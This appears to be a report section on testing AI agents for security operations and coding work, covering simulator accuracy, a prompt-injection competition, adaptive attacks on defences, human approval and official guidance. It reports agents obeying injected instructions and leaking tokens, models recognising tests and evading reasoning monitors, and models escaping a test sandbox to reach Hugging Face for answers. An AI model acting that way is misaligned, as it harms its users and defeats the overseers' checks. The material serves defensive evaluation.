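In software development, testers can submit pull requests with known flaws and open hostile issues. They should do this in a copy of the project with worthless credentials, but the copy has to run on the real build service. Isbarov and colleagues showed why the real service is needed by comparing GitInject's live results with those of AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, three simulators that replace an agent's tools with imitations. The comparison covered 69 attack channels (specific ways of carrying out an attack). On GitHub, 14 of them worked and 55 failed.

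| Simulator | Working attacks it detected (of 14) | Failed attacks it reported as working (of 55) | Agreement with the live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

AgentDojo classed 71.4% of the working attacks as safe, with a 95% interval of 45% to 88%. The other two classed all of them as safe, and given the small sample, their true miss rate is probably at least 78%.

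The theft of the token that GitHub's checkout step leaves in a configuration file shows the cause. The agent obeyed the attacker and ran the command that reads the file. On GitHub, the command returned the token. The simulated shell had no such file, so the command returned nothing and the attack appeared to fail. Some attacks that failed on a real runner appeared to succeed in the simulator, because it doesn't enforce the runner's sandbox and network rules.

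The last column shows how misleading overall accuracy can be. A program that always answered "safe" would also agree with 55 of the 69 live results, or 79.7%. Isbarov and colleagues point out that nobody designed these simulators to imitate a build runner, and that a simulator with the missing files and settings would do better.

Testing with a simulated model is even riskier. Pandey and Bhujang's log-injection study also used a mock analyst, a program written to reproduce the attack success rates reported in earlier research. When malicious log entries contained direct orders to ignore previous instructions and no defence was in place, the mock analyst labelled 92% of them benign, while the real model, gpt-4o-mini, labelled none of them benign.

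The mock did no better at ranking the attacks. Across the test conditions, the correlation between its predictions and the real results was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations, where 1 is a perfect match. It came close in one case, predicting 95% for forged structure in undefended summaries when the real figure was 96%, but a tester could not have known which prediction to trust. Pandey and Bhujang suggest using mocks only to generate hypotheses. Mocks are also useful for finding bugs in the test software before paying for a real model.

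### Red-teaming by people who adapt

All the statistics so far depend on future attacks resembling the ones in the test. A real attacker looks for an attack that works and then repeats it. Red-teamers do the same for the organisation.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a three-week public prompt injection competition with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI (NIST's AI testing centre) and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In each scenario, an agent was doing an ordinary job, such as reviewing a pull request, and the participant wrote one piece of text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and kept it out of its final answer.

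Participants hijacked every model at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded less often against coding agents (2.5%) than against agents using other tools (4.8%).

The attack success rate per attempt makes a model look safer than it is, because an organisation's main concern is whether a persistent attacker gets in at all. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but attackers still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate as they kept trying. A small red team can easily miss these weaknesses. At a success rate of 0.5%, a team that makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of finding nothing, and it needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

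These figures are not forecasts for a working SOC. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages an outsider usually lacks, but they had only one turn to persuade the agent. The models date from late 2025, and most ran without extended reasoning. Staff from some of the companies whose models were tested helped write the paper, although the competition hid the models' names from participants.

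Attacks that beat a strong model are the most useful to keep for later tests. The organisers took 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. The organisers released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and none on a closed model. An agent built on a strong closed model will probably resist all 95, so its owner will learn very little from testing with them. The organisers offer to run the full set on request.

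Defences need testing just as models do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Against most of the 12, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. One of the methods uses a language model to suggest variations on an attack, scores each by how well it worked, keeps the best and repeats.

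Two of them show how large the difference can be. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, much like the tags in the log tests, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1% of attacks from a fixed set got through, compared with more than 95% of attacks that adapted. Successful attacks often presented the harmful step as a formality required by the user's task, so repeating the request didn't help.

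Detectors that scan text for injections did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and the most resistant, PIGuard, still let 71% through. They nevertheless consider detectors worth having against unskilled attackers.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automatic search succeeded in 69%, while human red-teamers succeeded in all of them. But more than 500 people took part, so one hired tester shouldn't expect to match that. Automatic attackers also have biases. *Beam Model Technical Report* used one called Shade, which Gray Swan had trained against Claude models, and warns that this makes comparisons between models unreliable.

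Some of these attacks relied on feedback that a SOC wouldn't give an outsider, such as a detector's confidence score. But attackers can sometimes practise on their own copy of a system. Khan did this with Cline's public workflow, and anyone who can buy a commercial SOC agent can do the same. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving testers full details of the defences, which is safer than assuming attackers won't know them.

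The 12 defences all rely on a prompt, on training or on detecting the attack. None limits what the agent's tools can do, so the results are not evidence against separate credentials or read-only access. A red team should test those controls as well, and record for every attempt both whether the model obeyed and whether any harm followed. If the model often obeys but the controls always prevent harm, the organisation should know that it is relying entirely on the controls.

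### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in real use. The safety overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces the overview and argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests, sometimes without mentioning it.

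OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or reward it. If the product reveals the reasoning, a tester can search it for such passages, but finding none doesn't mean the model was unaware that it was being tested. The November card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes this check less dependable for newer models.

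A comparison of two models from one company doesn't establish how much recognising a test changes results in a SOC. The concern still matters in practice because staged security tests are often easy to spot. The EICAR hash in Elastic's test, for instance, is one of the best known in the field. A model that recognised it could give the file's verdict without searching, which Elastic's scoring accounts for. But the model might also infer that the whole intrusion was an exercise, and the scoring can't correct for that.

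Testers can make a planted attack harder to recognise by using ordinary machine names, real background traffic and a new, unpublished file. Shadow running helps more because live alerts are real. If the agent searches less thoroughly in live cases than in comparable staged ones, the staged results overstate its performance. The update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

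### Retesting after a change

A good test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and log formats tested, and changing even one setting can affect it. When the competition's organisers replayed 2,449 successful attacks on Kimi K2, about 30% worked with its extended reasoning on and 35% with it off. A new version can also be more resistant to attack. In a set of 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

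A team should keep every attack that has worked and run the whole collection after each change. One failed attempt doesn't prove that a weakness is gone, because many of the competition's successful attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. If an attack works half the time, there is about a 3% chance that it will fail five times in a row. The collection also becomes outdated as attackers change their methods, so the team has to put some of its effort into new attacks.

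Detecting a small decline in performance takes many test attacks. If a new version misses 6% of attacks and the old one missed 3%, a team would need to test each version on about 750 independent attacks to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Running both versions on the same attacks usually takes fewer, because the team can concentrate on the cases where their verdicts differ.

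The owner also has to know when something has changed. A vendor can replace the model behind a hosted agent without visibly changing the product, so a SOC should ask for a contract that requires the vendor to give notice and provide access to the new version before the switch.

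## Human approval, staged autonomy and official guidance

Tests can estimate how often an agent goes wrong, but an organisation still has to choose which of the agent's decisions a person should check. Checking helps only if the person notices the mistakes. In *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, Sabri calls human approval one of the least measured safeguards for agents.

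### Analysts working with an agent

Analysts appear to work faster and more accurately with an agent's help. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes an experiment in which the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, randomly assigned 148 people in SOC and incident response roles to use either Dropzone AI's agent or ordinary tools, Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. Everyone investigated two simulated alerts of the kind that reach an analyst after triage, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Those with the agent finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

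The Cloud Security Alliance also reports that analysts with the agent were "22–29% more accurate", meaning percentage points. According to its *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of them reached the right conclusion on the storage alert, compared with 68% of the analysts without the agent. On the failed logins, the figures were 85% and 63%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for the analysts without the agent, which doesn't match the alliance's headline figure.

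Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance and supported the project. The alliance says the company had no influence on the content, but the two announced the results together, and the experiment tested only Dropzone's agent. The experiment used only two alerts, so it couldn't show how often analysts accept a wrong verdict. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although about a third of the analysts without the agent were wrong, which suggests that analysts are poor judges of their own work.

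### When the agent's verdict is wrong

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested what analysts do when the agent's verdicts are wrong. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. In the trial, 167 security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations, and a control group worked without them. A third group received the emails in the agent's order of priority but didn't know an agent was involved.

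The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono replaced some of its verdicts with false ones and gave them plausible explanations. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that "not malicious" was right about 95% of the time.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's error | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly cleared a malicious email | Missed it too | 46% | 17% |
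| Correctly cleared a harmless email | Flagged it as malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | Flagged it too | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly flagged a malicious email | Missed it | 12% | 18% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The analysts relied heavily on the agent's reassurances, though they didn't accept its warnings without question. That reliance is a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

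Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent has cleared, and Microsoft's product closes those emails automatically. Automatic closure accounts for most of the trial's main reported gain, a 6.5-fold increase in malicious emails found per minute of analysts' time. But when the agent wrongly cleared malicious emails, analysts who saw its verdict still caught 54% of them, whereas automatic closure would have caught none.

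Bono also estimated the results for an agent that finds 80% of malicious emails, a rate close to Microsoft's own measurements. With automatic closure, the agent and its analysts together caught 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss.

The control group's results suggest that reviewers would catch more mistakes but also raise more false alarms if they decided before seeing the agent's verdict, as in shadow running.

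### Approval prompts in software development

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review won't reveal that an agent has already sent an SSH key to an attacker, because the theft leaves no trace in the code.

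Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

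Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does little to show whether users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic also tested people with dangerous commands. According to Hyrax's summary of the company's figures, the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89%.

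Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default for most of its subscribers, so it had a reason to make manual review look bad. The classifier also let through 116 dangerous commands, and a test on a fixed list doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who adapts. Still, manual review stopped about one dangerous command in seven, which makes it a weak last line of defence.

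Approval prompts often give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a set-up script permits whatever the script contains.

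Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired. A product that stops asking about an action after 20 approvals could permanently allow something the user approved only out of fatigue.

### The source of the 57% and the 30%

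Vectra AI argues that SOCs are less autonomous than vendors claim, citing figures that 57% of teams that run AI have a person review every verdict and only 30% let the AI carry out low-risk actions. Both figures come from the Prophet Security survey that Kohgadai summarised in August 2026. Only about 100 of its respondents ran AI in their SOC, so the percentages have a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

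Besides the 30%, another 13% of teams answering the same question let AI carry out medium-risk actions as well. A further 44% said their AI recommends actions for a person to carry out, and 13% limited it to read-only triage. The four answers add up to 100%, so each team evidently gave only one. In total, 43% let AI act alone in at least some cases, but none allowed full autonomy.

Checking every verdict is practical for many of these teams because the median organisation in the survey receives about 100 alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take about two eight-hour shifts, while a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would need more than 200 shifts.

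### Granting autonomy by type of action

Staged autonomy means giving an agent more freedom as evidence grows that it can use that freedom safely. Vectra AI describes a five-level scale for SOCs, published in an academic journal in July 2026 and adapted from one for self-driving cars. The levels are fully manual work, AI that advises, AI that acts with approval, AI that acts alone under set conditions, and AI that acts alone with minimal oversight.

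One level for a whole SOC is too coarse, because an agent may be reliable at finding a computer's owner and poor at deciding whether to disconnect it. The SOC should decide separately for each type of action, using the agent's measured error rate, the damage a mistake could do and whether staff can reverse it. The same applies in software development. A cautious policy might look like this:

| Action | Who decides at first | What would justify letting the agent act alone |
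|---|---|---|
| Add internal records to a case | The agent | Already allowed, with occasional checks |
| Label a bug report | The agent | Already allowed, if a maintainer samples the labels |
| End an employee's sessions | An analyst | Few wrong recommendations in shadow running, and a tested way to restore access |
| Dismiss an alert | An analyst | A low miss rate on planted attacks, and a continuing random audit |
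| Isolate a server | An analyst | The owner's advance agreement, for named servers only |
| Merge code or publish a release | A maintainer | Very hard to justify, since one mistake can reach every user |
| Delete files or logs | A senior member of staff | Nothing, unless a tested backup makes the deletion reversible |

The SOC should treat dismissing an alert as nearly irreversible. An analyst can reopen a dismissed alert with a click, but nobody does so without a reason to doubt the dismissal.

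The error rate matters because wrong actions can outnumber right ones. Suppose a share *q* of an agent's actions are right, each right action prevents damage *D* that would have occurred while waiting for approval, and each wrong one causes damage *L*. Acting without approval is worthwhile only if *qD* > (1 − *q*)*L*. If an agent suspended an account for every alert AIDA escalates, it would take about 10 right actions and 117 wrong ones a day, so *D* would have to be at least 12 times *L*. Ending a session might meet that condition, but isolating a payroll server probably wouldn't.

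The SOC also needs rules for withdrawing permission, for example after a serious mistake or a change of model. A daily cap on each action would limit the damage done before someone notices a problem.

### What a random audit finds

Once an agent can close alerts alone, a random audit is one way to find out how often it is wrong. Suppose it closes 8,000 alerts a day and wrongly dismisses eight of them. If analysts recheck a random 5%, they review 400 alerts a day and, on average, find one wrong dismissal every two and a half days and miss 19 others. At ten minutes per alert, the audit takes about 67 hours of work a day, or more than eight shifts.

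This assumes that the reviewers recognise every mistake. If they see the agent's verdict and miss 46% of the wrong dismissals, as in Bono's trial, they find one about every four and a half days. If the SOC hides the verdict and they miss 17%, they find one every three days.

The audit is therefore more useful for measuring the agent's error rate than for catching intruders. If reviewers who made no mistakes checked 12,000 alerts in a month and found 12 wrong dismissals, the SOC could estimate with 95% confidence that the agent wrongly dismisses between 4 and 14 alerts a day. Sudden changes are harder to detect. If the SOC raised an alarm whenever a week's audit found seven or more wrong dismissals, about 2% of normal weeks would trigger it by chance. If the agent's error rate doubled, the alarm would still go off in only about a third of weeks.

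The miss rate is the share of real attack alerts that the agent dismissed, so the SOC has to combine the audit of dismissals with a count of the real attacks the agent caught. Eight wrong dismissals in 8,000 is 0.1%, but the agent missed 1% of attack alerts if it correctly escalated 792 that day, and 80% if it escalated only two.

Reviewers can find more mistakes in the same time by concentrating on risky dismissals. Across the five common designs in ALERT-BENCH, investigations in which every search returned no results made up about a fifth of dismissals but about a third of missed attacks. The SOC should still choose part of the audit at random so that it can estimate the overall error rate fairly.

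### Are attacks too fast for approval?

Some practitioners argue that defenders can no longer wait for a person to act. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that it can detect and fix threats at machine speed. Kohgadai cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike on breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. The average was 29 minutes and the fastest 27 seconds. In Prophet Security's survey, the median organisation took 23 minutes to pick up an alert and about 45 to investigate it.

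Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* that human review fails quickly because reviewers lose concentration. The results from Anthropic and Bono support him by showing that human approval is unreliable, but that doesn't make an agent safe to run without it.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Both sides can therefore cite the warning, one for the speed of the attacks and the other for the importance of basic precautions.

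Much of the delay comes before anyone is asked for approval. AIDA took about 13 seconds per alert, so an agent could investigate immediately and call an analyst with a recommendation. This might be fast enough for an average intruder, but not for one who needs only 27 seconds.

For those cases, staff can approve a type of action in advance. Cautious officials, like supporters of faster response, accept some autonomy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) accepts autonomous actions that are narrow in scope, preapproved and reversible. It also suggests that AI could run several response playbooks at machine speed while people oversee high-impact decisions.

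Rules written in advance can also be too loose. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached. Participants who had to approve each action allowed 40% of the overreaching ones. In the initial sample, the share of overreaching actions blocked was 25 percentage points lower among those who first wrote their own rules, but only 16 of the 94 participants did so. A SOC should test a preapproved rule against past incidents before using it.

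The hardest cases for human approval are high-impact actions during a fast attack, such as disconnecting a group of servers to stop ransomware. The company could lose its network while waiting for approval, but acting on a false alarm could halt its business for a day. Public evidence doesn't show which risk is greater, partly because vendors such as Blackpoint Cyber publish their response times but not how often they wrongly suspend accounts.

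### What the Five Eyes agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers agents of all kinds and divides their risks into five categories:

| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
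|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for example because it checks permissions only at start-up | A compromised scheduling component lets an attacker use a support agent's old permissions and reach the billing system |
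| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | An insider asks a patching agent to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents accept each other's invented output as true, and one then selects a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide where the mistake began |

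In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an incident that illustrates the behaviour category. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software at OpenAI, reached the internet and gained access to Hugging Face's systems to get the solution to the test. The directorate sees such abilities as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but advises increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature.

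Above all, the six agencies say that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Organisations should start small, expand access in phases and reduce it after failures. Designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval, based on likelihood, impact and reversibility. A person should approve any high-impact action and any request to delete logs, and agents should run where they can't write to the logs. When uncertain, an agent should stop and pass the case to a person.

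The agencies advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards and testing methods mature. They concede that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

Taken literally, the limit to non-sensitive tasks would rule out most SOC agents, because they have to search confidential records. Yet the Australian agency's guidance on cyber defence, also from May 2026, lists AI-assisted alert triage as a good use. The most sensible reading is that an agent may investigate under tight limits while a person makes the consequential decisions, but the agencies don't explain how to reconcile the two positions.

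### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is working on more detailed rules in the form of overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An overlay is a fully specified selection of controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the project in August 2025. The planned overlays include ones for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

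On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, renamed because of a presidential order, still listed the overlays for AI agents as proposed. The only overlay with a published outline is for predictive AI, such as a model that scores transactions for fraud, and that outline dates from January.

For software development, the Five Eyes agencies refer organisations to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a set of general practices. Its companion for generative AI, SP 800-218A, mainly covers the development of AI models and systems. NIST plans to draw on SP 800-218A for the overlays, but it does not replace rules on when a company's coding agent may merge a change or use a publishing token.

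None of these documents sets an acceptable miss rate, the number of attacks an agent must face in testing or the share of its dismissals that people should recheck. The Australian agency suggests asking vendors for measured results from real operations, but doesn't define a good result. Without a set number, a vendor can call almost any agent compliant, though a single number might not suit both a hospital and a small shop.

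A SOC therefore has to choose its own limit on an agent's miss rate, and its analysts' miss rate on the same planted attacks is a reasonable starting point. A limit of 10%, the low end of Begimher and colleagues' estimate for experienced analysts, would allow the agent to miss one real alert a day if there were ten. To show that an agent meets a limit of 3%, the SOC would have to test it on about 100 independent attacks with no misses.
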